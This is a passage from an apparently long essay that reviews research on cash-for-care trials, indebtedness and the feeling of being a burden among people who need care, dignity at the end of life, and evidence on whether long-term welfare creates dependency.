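Everyone in the trials had volunteered in the hope of getting the allowance, and Brown and colleagues report that people who missed out were often "terribly disappointed". Disappointment may have lowered their ratings of agency care. Most people who used the allowance to hire someone chose a relative, and they may have hesitated to criticize that relative to an interviewer. Neither problem easily explains the health results, although interviewees also reported those themselves.

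### England's individual budgets

In England, 13 local authorities tried individual budgets, in which people were told how much money was available for their support and could decide how to use it. *Evaluation of the Individual Budgets Pilot Programme* (Glendinning, Challis and colleagues, 2008) compared 510 people who were randomly offered a budget with 449 who were not. After six months, 48 per cent of those offered a budget felt in control of their daily lives, against 41 per cent of the others, a significant difference. Overall quality of life and psychological wellbeing were about the same in both groups. But only 45 per cent of those who accepted a budget had a support plan in place by then, so the trial was a weak test of the budgets' effects.

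Older people gained the least. Those offered a budget felt no more in control than the others (42 per cent against 43), and 45 per cent of them scored as at risk of psychological ill-health, against 29 per cent of the others. Some told interviewers that they feared overspending, filling in forms wrongly or having to dismiss a carer and face legal action. Some had taken a budget only because their social worker suggested it.

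Relatives or others answered for some of the older people, which weakens the evidence that budgets harmed their wellbeing. A daughter who had taken on the paperwork, for example, may have been describing her own state of mind. When Glendinning and colleagues left out those answers, the gap shrank to 36 per cent against 31 and was no longer statistically significant. The American results also count against the idea that old age makes people unsuited to directing their help, since older people in Arkansas and New Jersey became much more satisfied with their lives.

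Older people in Florida gained less, and only 42 per cent of those offered the allowance ever received it. Counsellors there thought that anyone who needed a lot of help with the spending plan probably could not manage their own care, so they did not give that help. Arkansas required counsellors to get plans finished within 45 days, and most older people there received the allowance.

### What the trials leave open

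Neither the American trials nor the English one used a scale of self-respect or self-esteem. The GHQ-12, the wellbeing questionnaire in the English trial, includes questions about losing confidence in oneself and thinking of oneself as worthless. But the answers are added to those about sleep, worry and enjoyment, so the total cannot show whether older people thought less of themselves or were just anxious about the forms.

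The question about control over daily life comes closer to self-respect, but it measures how much say people have, not how much they think they deserve. Someone may feel in control because her assistant does what she asks, yet think she would have no right to object if he stopped. The English interviewers also asked whether care workers always treated people with respect, and the share who said yes was similar in the two groups, at 80 and 77 per cent. In the Kenyan comparison of cash with aid programmes, recipients' opinion of the help also improved more clearly than their sense of being treated as equals.

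Later research has mostly examined the same kinds of outcome. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people who directed their own care rated it significantly higher on four of five aspects of satisfaction, including how helpers behaved towards them. *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of Cash and Counseling participants and found that they still had unmet needs, notably involving health problems, unsuitable surroundings and relief for family carers. *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019) put the number of Americans managing their own services at over 1.1 million. With so many users, researchers could easily add Renger's four questions about equal rights to a routine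 survey.

### The burden of being an employer

Hiring and supervising someone is work, and illness may leave a person little energy for it. Brown and colleagues found that people who left the programme by choice often did so because the allowance was too low, they were satisfied with agency care, or they had trouble with an employer's duties. Of those who did not use their allowance to hire anyone, between a third and a half had tried to and failed.

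A scheme can handle the paperwork and leave the decisions to the recipient. The American bookkeeping service did this, and an agency can do it by employing the assistant whom the recipient chooses. Community Care, a British trade magazine, reported that at one English site just over a quarter of older people with budgets had the council manage the account. However, Glendinning and colleagues describe some council-managed budgets under which nothing else changed. If the same carer comes at the same time to do the same things, the recipient has no more control than before.

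### The assistant's position

Recipients who direct their own help also direct another person's work. Directly hired workers in the American trials earned about as much as agency workers and were happier with their pay, but they reported more emotional strain and felt less appreciated by the recipient's family and friends. Brown and colleagues attributed this to the many workers who were relatives and felt constantly on call. Directly hired workers who were not related to the recipient reported about the same strain as agency workers. More than two-thirds of directly hired workers had already been caring for the recipient unpaid, and they continued to work many unpaid hours after being hired.

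Some philosophers who study care think the ideal of control misrepresents how people live. Lykkegaard and Delmar draw on the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup, who held that people always depend on one another and that every relationship involves power. The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has criticised ideals of independence for hiding the work of carers and leaving out people like her daughter.

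The movement can accept that everyone depends on others, since Roberts could not have lived a day without help. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who treats the assistant as a pair of hands. An employer can respect herself without putting her own claims above her assistant's. She is entitled to decide how he washes her hair, but not to expect him to work through his daughter's birthday because he has become a friend. Keeping to agreed hours and paying for extra ones protects him and lets her ask for what she needs without wondering whether she is imposing.

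### People who need support to decide

Some people cannot manage a budget, and a few cannot say in words what they want. If self-respect depended on managing everything alone, these people would be left out again, this time for lacking administrative skills. Cash and Counseling let participants name a representative, often a relative or friend, to help them make decisions or to decide for them. Arkansas and New Jersey did not allow the representative to also be the paid worker, so one person could not both set the wages and receive them.

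Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005) report in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* that more than half of their participants were elderly or cognitively impaired, so the results do not come only from young people with physical disabilities. Counsellors in New Jersey thought that nearly all representatives acted in the person's best interest. That is reassuring about theft and neglect, but a son can act in what he sees as his father's best interest without ever consulting him.

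A supporter can help someone decide without deciding for them. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires governments to provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity, which includes making binding decisions such as signing a contract. A supporter might arrange for a man with a learning disability to spend a morning with each of two assistants and then ask him which he preferred. If he does not speak, the supporter can watch which one he relaxes with. The supporter may still misread him, so he needs to be able to change assistants later.

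### When control is real

The power to dismiss an assistant is of little use to recipients who cannot find a replacement. Many people in rural Arkansas could find no one to hire except a relative, and it is hard to dismiss a family member. Providers can help by keeping a register of people looking for work, arranging emergency cover, and letting recipients return to agency care without a new assessment.

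The budget also has to cover the help a person has been assessed as needing. Arkansas paid agencies $12.36 an hour but based its allowance on $8, using the difference to fund counselling and bookkeeping. It then reduced the total to reflect how much of their planned care people usually received. At the average reduction, to 86 per cent, someone assessed as needing 40 hours a month would have got about $275, enough for 34 hours at $8. In practice the state topped up the hourly amount, and Brown and colleagues say that none of the three states paid less than the expected cost of the approved care. Their results therefore don't show how people manage on a budget that is too small. When a council sets such a budget, recipients have to decide which meals to miss, so the council also shifts the blame onto them.

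Recipients need to know how officials calculate their budgets. According to *The National Evaluation of the Individual Budget Programme*, a summary of the English trial, few people understood how theirs had been calculated. For example, a woman who gets £90 a week and does not know that this amount assumes her sister cooks her dinner has no reason to tell officials that her sister has moved away.

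Recipients should also be free to refuse a particular assistant or task, and to decline to direct their help at all. A 90-year-old who wants an agency to send someone at eight each morning, and doesn't want to handle payroll, has made a reasonable decision. She should still be able to say who may bathe her, change the time and complain if the carer is rude.

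## Giving something back: debt and the feeling of being a burden

A woman who hires and instructs her own carer may still feel that she takes more from other people than she gives them. She may feel indebtedness, the discomfort of owing something in return. Or she may feel like a burden and be distressed by how her care affects others, which researchers call self-perceived burden. Either feeling can occur without the other. A dying mother, for example, may think she owes nothing to the daughter she brought up and still hate to see her exhausted.

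Feeling indebted or feeling like a burden is not in itself a loss of self-respect. A man with a mortgage owes his bank a great deal but would still complain if it overcharged him. But a recipient who cannot repay her helpers may conclude that she has no right to complain about them, or that her needs matter less than the trouble of meeting them.

### What makes a debt feel large

In *The Gift* (1925), the anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued that people in many societies had a duty to give, to accept and to repay. He described clan leaders humbling their rivals with lavish gifts, and thought that charity still had some of this effect on the people who received it.

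In 1960 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that there is a universal norm of reciprocity, under which people should help those who have helped them and should not injure them. In Chung's summary of his account, the obligation grows with the value of the help, which depends on how badly the recipient needed it, the helper's resources and motives, and whether he was free to refuse. The poorest recipients are therefore likely to feel the largest obligations while having the least to give back. Gouldner did not specify what the return should be, whereas another sociologist, George Homans, expected it to be roughly equal to what the person had received.

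The psychologist Martin Greenberg (1980), in *A Theory of Indebtedness*, tried to say more exactly what determines the size of a debt. He proposed the formula

I = x₁B + x₂C

where I is the indebtedness, B is the recipient's net benefit and C is the helper's net cost. The weights x₁ and x₂ show how much each counts, and Greenberg expected the benefit to count for more. Suppose that a neighbour offers to drive a woman to hospital, and that x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1. The scores are invented.

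| What the neighbour does | Benefit (B) | Cost (C) | Indebtedness (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives her there on his way to work | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Loses a day's pay to drive her there | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Loses a day's pay, but the car breaks down and she misses her appointment | 0 | 8 | 8 |

People feel indebted for help even when it fails. They feel less indebted if they think the helper acted for his own benefit, and more if they asked for the help. Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of locus of help initiation and type of outcome*, compared requested help with help that was offered or imposed, and found that requested help created the strongest sense of obligation. This may be another reason why people who need help wait for an offer.

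Whether people expect help also affects how indebted they feel. In *Reactions To Receiving Expected And Unexpected Help From A Person Who Violates* (1977), 60 white South African high-school students won a prize in a contest after the quizmaster gave them hints. Those who had not expected his help felt more obliged to him than those who had. A benefit paid every month under a published rule should therefore leave recipients feeling less indebted than one that an official seems to grant as a favour, though winning a quiz prize is very different from receiving a pension.

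### Help that people cannot repay

Greenberg and Solomon Shapiro reported in 1971 that people who needed help were less willing to ask for it when they did not expect to be able to return it. In Chung's two experiments, recipients liked a helper just as much when they could not return the favour. The results are compatible, because someone may like a neighbour and still not want to ask him for another lift.

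Gergen, Ellsworth and colleagues (1975), in *Obligation, Donor Resources, And Reactions To Aid In Three Cultures*, studied how recipients react to what a donor asks for in return. Students in Japan, Sweden and the United States played a gambling game, and when they had nearly run out of chips, another player sent them some. The donor asked them to return the same number later, to return them with interest, or to give nothing back. In all three countries, recipients on the whole liked the donor best when he asked for an equal return, and less when he asked for extra or for nothing.

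A loan of chips makes the recipient a fellow player who has had bad luck, and he can repay it from his next win, but a family that has lost its farm has no similar gain to expect. The students also rated the donor, not themselves, so the experiment shows that people can dislike free gifts but not that such gifts lower their self-respect.

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to HCPLive's *unconditional offers to help demonstrate more gratitude*, people who received unconditional offers thought better of the helper's motives, felt more grateful and were more eager to reciprocate than people who received conditional offers. In the conditional group, which had only about 21 people, eight (38 per cent) paid back less than they were supposed to when they had the chance, although seven of the eight still paid something. If both experiments are right, recipients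 may want to be able to repay but resent a helper who makes repayment a condition of help.

### Gratitude and relationships without accounts

Gratitude and indebtedness often occur together, and many psychologists used to treat them as the same feeling, but a giver's expectations affect them differently. People asked to imagine receiving a gift say that the more the giver expected in return, the more indebted and less grateful they would feel, and the less likely they would be to help the giver in future. A charity that reminds recipients of all it has done for them may therefore make them less grateful.

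It is uncertain whether gratitude or indebtedness leads people to return help. A well-known 2006 study found that people who had received help gave more in return and that gratitude accounted for this. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* repeated the study and added a measure of indebtedness. This time, receiving help did not lead people to give more, and neither feeling was associated with what they gave. Providers should not assume that a recipient who gives nothing back is ungrateful.

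People also keep track of what they owe each other in some relationships and not in others. The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give benefits and expect comparable ones back, from communal relationships, in which they give according to need. *Reactions to a Request for a Benefit in Communal and Exchange Relationships* (1977) predicts that people will like a helper who asks for a favour in return more if they expect an exchange relationship, and less if they expect a communal one.

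In a 1979 study by Clark and Mills, unmarried men helped an attractive woman, who then either repaid them or did not. Men who had learned that she was married liked her better if she repaid them, but men who thought she was single and keen to meet people liked her less if she did. Prompt repayment suggested that she wanted to settle the debt and have nothing more to do with them.

A mother who insists on paying her son £10 for every visit may hurt him in the same way. But if she never pays her professional carer for the extra hour he stays on Fridays, she is treating a job as a friendship, and he may be too polite to tell her. Some people still feel indebted in a communal relationship, and ill people often feel worst about the relatives who would never keep count of what they give.

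### Feeling like a burden

Nurses and doctors had long known that patients worry about being a burden, but they had no standard way to measure this worry until 2003. According to *Intervention and coping strategies for self-perceived burden of patients with cancer*, Cousineau and colleagues then published a scale covering patients' worries about their carers' physical health, their carers' emotions and the cost of care. In the ten-item version that nurses use in China, patients rate each worry from 1 (never) to 5 (always), for a total of 10 to 50. A score below 20 counts as no burden, 20 to 29 as mild, 30 to 39 as moderate, and 40 or more as severe.

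Christine McPherson and her colleagues interviewed people with advanced cancer and described the feeling of being a burden as a concern for others that brings guilt and a diminished sense of self. The concern is often reasonable. A woman who worries that her husband has not slept for a week is giving his interests proper weight. She loses self-respect only if she neglects her own interests, for example by hiding her pain so that he will not get up. A scale that measures the feeling of being a burden would give her a high score whether she asked for a night nurse or said nothing.

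McPherson, Keith Wilson and Mary Ann Murray reviewed the research on dying patients in 2007. According to their work, 19 to 65 per cent of palliative care patients are strongly distressed by the belief that they are a burden, a range that *How palliative care patients’ feelings of being a burden to others* repeats. The range is wide partly because researchers ask different questions of people at different stages of illness.

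A newer study, *Exploring the anxiety, depression and perceived burden in advanced cancer*, followed patients and their family caregivers for a year. Of the patients, 142 (32.6 per cent) said they felt like a burden to their caregiver, but only one caregiver said that caring was a burden. Some caregivers probably answered out of loyalty, but a gap this large suggests that many patients overestimate how much their families resent the work. The patients who felt like a burden were also more anxious and depressed.

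| Average score (higher is worse) | Felt like a burden | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Anxiety after 12 months | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Depression at the start | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Depression after 12 months | 9.3 | 2.4 |

The gap widened over the year. Depression also makes people think that others would be better off without them, so we can't conclude from this that feeling like a burden makes people depressed. Because many people with advanced cancer die within a year, the later scores come from those who lived long enough to answer.

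### Lost dignity and the wish to die

Rodríguez-Prat, Monforte-Royo and colleagues (2016), in *Patient Perspectives of Dignity, Autonomy and Control at the End of Life*, combined 21 interview and case studies covering 400 participants. Dependence and being a burden came up in 19 of the studies. Patients tended to feel useless and like a burden when they had lost a role, such as running a household or holding a senior job. Some dreaded that their families would remember them as incapable.

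Rodríguez-Prat and colleagues found that the patients who kept a good opinion of themselves through the same losses thought of dignity as something they had regardless of their circumstances, often for religious or other personal reasons. Patients who based their dignity on autonomy or control felt that illness undermined it. This contrast is close to the difference between self-respect and self-esteem, and is some evidence that the distinction matters to people who are dying. We cannot tell from the interviews whether a nurse could teach a patient to think this way in her last months.

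At least five of the 21 studies concerned patients who wanted to hasten their deaths, so the review probably overstates how common such thoughts are. Oregon's yearly reports have listed being a burden as a concern for roughly half of those who died under the state's assisted-dying law, and Health Canada's report on 2022 listed it for a little over a third of people who had an assisted death. Doctors report these reasons and can record several for each patient. Far more of the Oregon patients were concerned about losing autonomy, so the figures do not show how many would have chosen to live if they had not felt like a burden.

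They still give providers a reason to act before anyone makes such a request. If a man wants to die partly because his care is using up his wife's savings, paying for the care removes one of his reasons, so it would be wrong to treat his wish only as a matter of mood.

### The 2025 study of disabled patients

Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A study of the mediating effect of self-perceived burden*, surveyed 229 disabled patients at a hospital in Sichuan, China. About 68 per cent felt like a burden, though the average score of 23.55 on the burden scale counts as mild. Patients who scored higher on burden tended to report a greater loss of dignity on the Patient Dignity Inventory. The correlation was 0.46, so differences in one score account for about a fifth of the differences in the other.

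Tang and colleagues also concluded that patients who found their lives more meaningful felt like less of a burden and, partly for that reason, lost less dignity. They estimated that feeling like less of a burden accounted for about 20 per cent of the link between meaning and dignity.

Feeling like a burden may reduce patients' sense of dignity, but the data cannot establish this because the researchers questioned each patient only once. Rough treatment on the ward could just as easily make patients feel undignified and then see themselves as a nuisance, or severe pain could cause both feelings. The statistical model assumes that meaning comes first, then burden, then dignity, and a model with a different order might fit as well. Even the chosen model fell short of the researchers' own standard on two measures of fit (0.713 and 0.838, when they wanted more than 0.90).

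The Patient Dignity Inventory itself includes a question about feeling like a burden, so some of the correlation is built in. Tang and colleagues treat a score below 25 as undamaged dignity, but the inventory has 25 questions, each scored at least 1. A patient who reported no distress would score 25 and be classed as having mildly damaged dignity. This is why every patient in the study fell into a damaged category.

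About half the patients were aged 18 to 35, and nearly two-thirds had been ill for less than a year. The researchers did not record whose disability was temporary, so the findings may not apply to people who will need care for decades. Providers can still use the finding that patients worried more about the cost of their care than about their carers' health or emotions. Over a quarter of the patients were paying for their treatment themselves.

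### Letting recipients contribute

The most direct way to make people feel like less of a burden is to make caring for them easier. A health service that pays for treatment and sends a night nurse twice a week gives a patient reason to believe that her husband is coping, whereas reassurance alone is easy to disbelieve. In Greenberg's formula, the service reduces the cost to the husband without changing the benefit to her.

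Recipients also need chances to help other people. *Helping the needy helps the self* (Fisher, Nadler and colleagues, 1981) found that helping somebody in great need improved the helper's opinion of himself more than helping somebody in little need. If so, a provider that does everything for recipients denies them one of the main benefits of helping. It also follows that invented jobs are a poor substitute for giving real help. A retired nurse in a care home will know the difference between folding napkins that staff later refold and sitting with a frightened new resident.

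van Leeuwen, van Loon and colleagues (2019), in *What does quality of life mean to older adults?*, drew together 48 studies of more than 3,400 older people living at home in 11 Western countries. Having a role and things to do was one of the nine areas of life that mattered to them. In one of the Swedish studies, 17 people over 75 who were seriously ill or dying described what made life good, and one of the six themes was still being important to other people. People can have this even when they can do very little. In a Hong Kong study that Rodríguez-Prat and colleagues reviewed, losing a social role brought dying patients closer to their families, who saw the time left as a chance for them to pass on what they knew.

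Helpers can make it easier for recipients to give something back by accepting small gifts and thanks. Many care agencies forbid staff to take presents, with good reason, because a confused client may give away her savings. But a carer who refuses a slice of cake may be refusing the only return the client can make. An agency could let carers share food with clients, forbid gifts of money, and ask staff to report any other gift. Greenberg quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who thought that receiving a benefit gratefully paid the first instalment of the debt. On this view, a carer lets the recipient repay part of the debt by accepting her thanks instead of insisting that the help was nothing.

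Contributory schemes, such as state pensions that workers pay for through their wages, let people give before they need help. Mauss thought that workers had earned security against unemployment, sickness and old age because wages did not repay all that they had given to society. On that view, a pensioner is collecting a debt. But the dignity of receiving a pension this way depends on having contributed, so these schemes do less for someone whose disability has always prevented them from working. Governments can include more people by counting years spent raising children or caring for relatives as contributions, but some people will still have none.

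Time banks have the same weakness. Members earn a credit for each hour they help another member and can exchange it for an hour of help. This suits people whose needs are modest. But a woman who needs 14 hours of help a week and can offer 2, perhaps by telephoning lonely members, would fall behind by 12 hours a week, or 624 hours a year. Her account is meant to show that she contributes, but every month she would see in it how little she gives. Time banks should record only the hours that members give.

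The Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov devised dignity therapy for people near death. A therapist asks the patient what she has done that mattered, what she has learned and what she wants her family to know, then edits the conversation into a document for her to leave them. In a trial that Chochinov and colleagues published in 2011, 326 patients completed dignity therapy, ordinary palliative care or another kind of supportive conversation. Dignity therapy did not reduce measured distress more than the alternatives. But patients who received it were more likely to say that their care had increased their sense of dignity and would help their families, so it may work partly by letting patients give them something. Tang and colleagues note that most research on the therapy concerns advanced cancer and that its effect on disabled patients still needs study.

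### When providers demand a return

If people like to give something back, a government might conclude that it should require them to. Some governments make claimants work, look for work or attend courses to keep their benefits. Defenders of these requirements, such as the American political scientist Lawrence Mead, argue that they treat claimants as equals, because society expects everyone else to work too. The argument has some force, because a provider that never expects anything of recipients may have decided that they have nothing to offer.

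Equals can bargain over terms, but a claimant who will go hungry without the money cannot, so the terms have to be fair without any bargaining. Suppose a man receives £90 a week and has to sweep streets for 30 hours to keep it, alongside council sweepers who earn £12 an hour. He does £360 worth of work for £90, which he could have repaid in seven and a half hours. Gergen's students disliked donors who wanted interest on a few chips, and this man is repaying four times what he received while he can see others getting the proper wage for the same work.

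A work requirement can humiliate claimants even when the hours are fair. Officials may assign them work that nobody wants done, or make them wear clothing that identifies them to passers-by as claimants. These arrangements are hard to explain as repayment, since the public gains nothing from pointless work. They make more sense as a warning to others or a test for laziness, and an honest claimant has good reason to feel insulted.

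Having to prove that one has looked for work can also be degrading. In 1998 the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued that an unemployed person with few skills has to persuade an official that he has tried to find work and that nobody wants him. Until then, he may have avoided thinking of himself that way.

A government that wants claimants to contribute could offer them real jobs at the normal wage and let them refuse unsuitable ones. It could also count what they already do as a contribution, such as looking after a grandchild so that the child's parent can work. As with disability assessments, people who will never be able to contribute should have to prove this only once.

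## Whether long-term support makes people dependent

Governments that make claimants work for their benefits usually say they want to end dependency. They worry that people who live on support for years lose the will to provide for themselves, and lose their standing among neighbours who do. The American political scientist Charles Murray made the best-known modern statement of this worry in *Losing Ground* (1984), which examines the federal anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s and after.

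Murray's argument was mainly about incentives. His Law of Unintended Rewards holds that paying people who are in some condition, such as being out of work, makes it more worthwhile to be in that condition. He imagined a young couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a baby. Under the new rules they do about as well if they stay unmarried and Harold moves in and out of work to keep their benefits. In a passage reproduced on the website Mormonr, Murray emphasised that the rules encouraged periodic unemployment more than permanent unemployment. In this account, Harold is responding to the financial incentives and has not lost the will to work.

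Murray made a separate argument about status in *Saving the Poor from Welfare*, an extract in Reason that he adapted from the book. He argued that the programmes had taken status away from poor people who supported themselves, such as a single mother who worked full-time for barely more than welfare would have paid her. He suggested scrapping federal support for people of working age, apart from unemployment insurance. Once dependence had serious disadvantages, he thought, people would again look up to those who supported themselves.

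He accepted that many people would be left without support, and expected local services and charities to help those who were looking for work. But these people would then depend on someone's goodwill instead of a legal right, so the change might lower the poorest people's self-respect more than it raised anyone else's.

Murray's evidence came largely from national trends. Unemployment among black men aged 18 and 19, for example, was 40 per cent higher in 1966–80, when the government spent heavily on job programmes, than in 1951–65, when it spent little. Much else changed between those periods. The economists David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers objected in 1986 that the real value of welfare benefits had fallen since the early 1970s while the share of children living with single mothers had kept rising.

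Murray also asked readers to imagine that their child was about to be orphaned and to choose between two families. The first is often hungry, but the parents work hard and will make sure the child studies. The second has plenty of food, provided by others, but the parents have never worked and cannot oversee the child's education. Nearly everyone would choose the first family, but the example assumes what it is meant to prove, because the second family is also worse at raising children. A fairer test would compare the same parents with and without benefits.

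### "Dependency" as a label

The philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon responded to Murray and the wider debate by examining the word "dependency". Their *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994) distinguishes four meanings: relying on others for a living, lacking a separate legal identity (as married women once did), living under an outside ruler, and having a needy or weak-willed character.

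Before industrialisation, "dependent" described anyone who worked for somebody else. That included most men, and the word carried no individual shame. In the nineteenth century, white workingmen claimed that wages made them independent, and "dependent" came to describe people without wages, such as paupers and housewives. By the 1980s, Americans mostly used it for single mothers on welfare, often to imply a defect of character. Hardly anyone used it for retired people on Social Security, farmers with government loans or companies that the government had bailed out.

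Fraser and Gordon argue that the label "dependent" makes poverty look like a personal failing. The label could also serve employers. *Thirty years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2026), by the American anti-poverty organisation CLASP, reports that officials had long kept benefits low partly because they worried that recipients, especially Black recipients, would otherwise turn down low-paid domestic and farm work.

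The history of the word "dependency" can't settle whether long-term support harms people. Fraser and Gordon grant that being on welfare may demoralise many recipients, although they blame the stigma of the programme. Their argument is more useful as a warning against judging people's character from how long they have received benefits. Ten years on benefits shows only that a family has depended on them for a living.

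People use "dependency trap" for three problems. Benefits may fall so fast as earnings rise that people gain little by working. People may lose skills and confidence while they are out of work, or children may grow up expecting to claim benefits because their parents did. Each problem would need a different remedy.

### When work pays little

Suppose a woman without a job receives £150 a week in benefit. She could work for £12 an hour, but travelling to the job would cost her £15 a week. The table shows what she would have left after travel, ignoring tax, if officials cut her benefit by £1 for every £1 she earned, and if they cut it by 50p.

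| Hours worked | Earnings | Left after travel, £1 rule | Left after travel, 50p rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £150 | £150 |
| 10 | £120 | £135 | £195 |
| 20 | £240 | £225 | £255 |
| 30 | £360 | £345 | £345 |

Under the £1 rule, working ten hours leaves her £15 poorer than staying at home, and working twenty hours brings in only £3.75 an hour. The 50p rule is much better for her. But if another office helps with her rent and also cuts that help by 50p for each extra pound she earns, she again keeps nothing, even though neither office's rule is particularly harsh.

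Withdrawing a benefit more slowly as earnings rise costs more and affects more people. A £150 benefit would end at earnings of £150 if it fell by £1 for each pound earned, and at £300 if it fell by 50p. Someone earning £200 would get nothing under the first rule. Under the second, they would get £50 but lose 50p of any extra pound they earned, so they would have slightly less reason to work longer hours.

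The rules for reclaiming also matter. The 30-hour job would end her claim and make her £195 a week better off. If the job then ended and she had to wait four weeks for a new claim, she would lose £600, more than she gained in her first three weeks of work. A woman who turns down a job for this reason may have as much confidence and ambition as anyone.

Research in poorer countries helps to separate the effect of withdrawing money from the effect of having it. In *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2016) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in Honduras, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua and the Philippines. Combining the results, they estimated that a typical programme would reduce the share of adults in work by 0.4 percentage points, from 56 per cent, and shorten the average working week of 21 hours by about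 five minutes. Either effect could easily be zero. The estimates were slightly positive for men and slightly negative for women, though those for women were much less certain, ranging from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 2.4.

This is good evidence that modest, steady payments do not make poor people stop working. It is weaker evidence against Murray, because recipients of these payments lost little or nothing by earning more. Once a household qualified, it received the same amount whatever it earned, for between two and nine years. Even in the Mexican programme Progresa, where officials chose households by their assets, Banerjee and colleagues estimated that families lost benefits worth at most about 15% of any extra money they had to spend. The payments were also too small to live on. Banerjee and colleagues note that some programmes in rich countries do slightly reduce work.

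### How long people stay

Murray's critics and supporters both wanted to know how long people stayed on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American cash benefit for poor families until 1996. Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood used a national survey to follow families from 1968 to 1988. *Welfare Spell Dynamics*, from ASPE, the research office of the US health department, reproduces their estimates.

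| Length of one unbroken stay | Share of people starting a stay | Share of people on AFDC on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 48.9% | 14.2% |
| 3–4 years | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 5–7 years | 12.5% | 15.3% |
| 8 years or more | 18.6% | 55.8% |

The two columns describe the same programme. If ten women start claiming every January, and nine stay for a year and one for ten years, then after a decade nine short-stayers and ten long-stayers are claiming on any given day. The long-stayers are 53 per cent of claimants, although only one in ten of the women who start claiming stays long. A count of claimants on a single day shows where the money goes, but it greatly overstates how likely a new claimant is to stay long.

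The difference affected policy. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, the Reagan administration became more interested in reform partly because Bane and Ellwood found in 1983 that 65 per cent of current recipients would eventually spend eight or more years on welfare. AEI also notes that they found most stays were fairly short. In September 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted a congressional committee's figure of 13 years as the average total stay of families enrolled at any given moment. That figure is sound, but the same kind of data gives an average of 6.1 years for everyone who ever claimed.

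Long stays were still common. Many people left and came back, and ASPE reports an estimate from monthly data that 35 per cent of recipients would spend more than five years on AFDC over their lives. Designers need to know whether the time on welfare itself made it harder for them to leave.

Long-term support can appear to make people dependent even when it doesn't. Suppose 50 women each have a 50 per cent chance of leaving support in any year, and another 50 each have a 10 per cent chance. Each woman's chance stays the same, but 30 per cent of the women leave in the first year and only about 13 per cent of those remaining leave in the fifth, because nearly all the women with the higher chance have already gone.

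Much of the difference between short and long stays could be predicted from women's circumstances when they first claimed. ASPE reports estimates that 63 per cent of women with less than nine years of schooling would receive AFDC for five years or more, compared with 24 per cent of those who had finished high school. Welfare cannot have caused a lack of schooling that came before the first claim. *How Important is Welfare Dependence?* analysed six years of monthly records on women who headed households and found no strong evidence that staying longer in itself made them less likely to leave.

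Unemployment may still do harm that welfare records miss. For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), the economists Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 invented job applications to American employers. Employers replied less often to applicants who had been out of work longer, and most of the drop came in the first eight months of unemployment. Because the applicants were invented, an actual loss of skill or confidence cannot explain the drop. A real applicant might well lose confidence after a year of rejections, but the employers would have caused that loss.

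### Parents and children

Children of claimants are more likely to claim, but this may be because poverty and illness also run in families. Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad (2014), in *Family Welfare Cultures*, addressed this by studying Norwegian parents who appealed after being refused disability insurance. Appeals are assigned to judges at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Parents who get a lenient judge are therefore no sicker or poorer, on average, than parents who get a strict one. If the children of parents with lenient judges later claim more often, the parent's award is the likely reason.

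A parent's award raised an adult child's chance of receiving disability insurance by 6 percentage points over the next five years and by 12 points after ten. About 3 per cent of these children would have received the insurance if the judge had refused their parent. Children whose parents received an award also became less likely to work or to go into higher education. Awards to close neighbours had little if any effect.

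Dahl and colleagues doubted that parents were teaching their children how to apply and appeal, since parents who lost their appeals had learned this too. They thought the children of successful parents might have become more hopeful about applying or attached less stigma to it. The children were also more likely to report the same type of medical disorder as their parent, which could mean that they had learned which claims succeeded or had recognised a condition they really had.

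The finding does not show that the children had lost self-respect. A daughter with a bad back who would once have been too ashamed to claim may now think she has the same right to help as her father. The results also apply only to families whose cases could have been decided either way, and Dahl and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra claims did more good than harm.

By contrast, a newer study suggests that long-term support can harm recipients' children. *Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance* (Gordon Dahl and Anne Gielen, 2021) examines a 1993 Dutch reform that applied stricter rules to existing claimants below a certain age and exempted older ones. Children of parents who lost some or all of their benefit were 11 per cent less likely to claim disability insurance as adults. They also earned about 2 per cent more, stayed in education longer and used fewer drugs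 for mental health problems. This is the strongest evidence here for Murray's side, at least where parents can find other income, and it deserves more weight than the correlations politicians usually quote.

### Fear of dependency in relief

Aid agencies sometimes cut food aid for fear of a "dependency syndrome". *Food aid and dependency syndrome in Ethiopia* reports that governments use the same fear to justify making hungry households do heavy public works for their aid.

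Paul Harvey and Jeremy Lind examined this idea in a 2005 report for the Overseas Development Institute (ODI). According to ENN's summary, *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief*, they found little evidence that relief undermines people's initiative. People also depended on relief less than agencies assumed, partly because deliveries were too unreliable. ODI's *Dependency and humanitarian relief* adds that worry about dependency can affect how much relief people receive, and when. These findings don't rule out harm, and unreliable relief is a poor test of what reliable relief would do. The immediate risk of cutting rations too early is clearer, because it leaves people hungry, whereas a family that expects the next delivery can plant seed instead of eating it.

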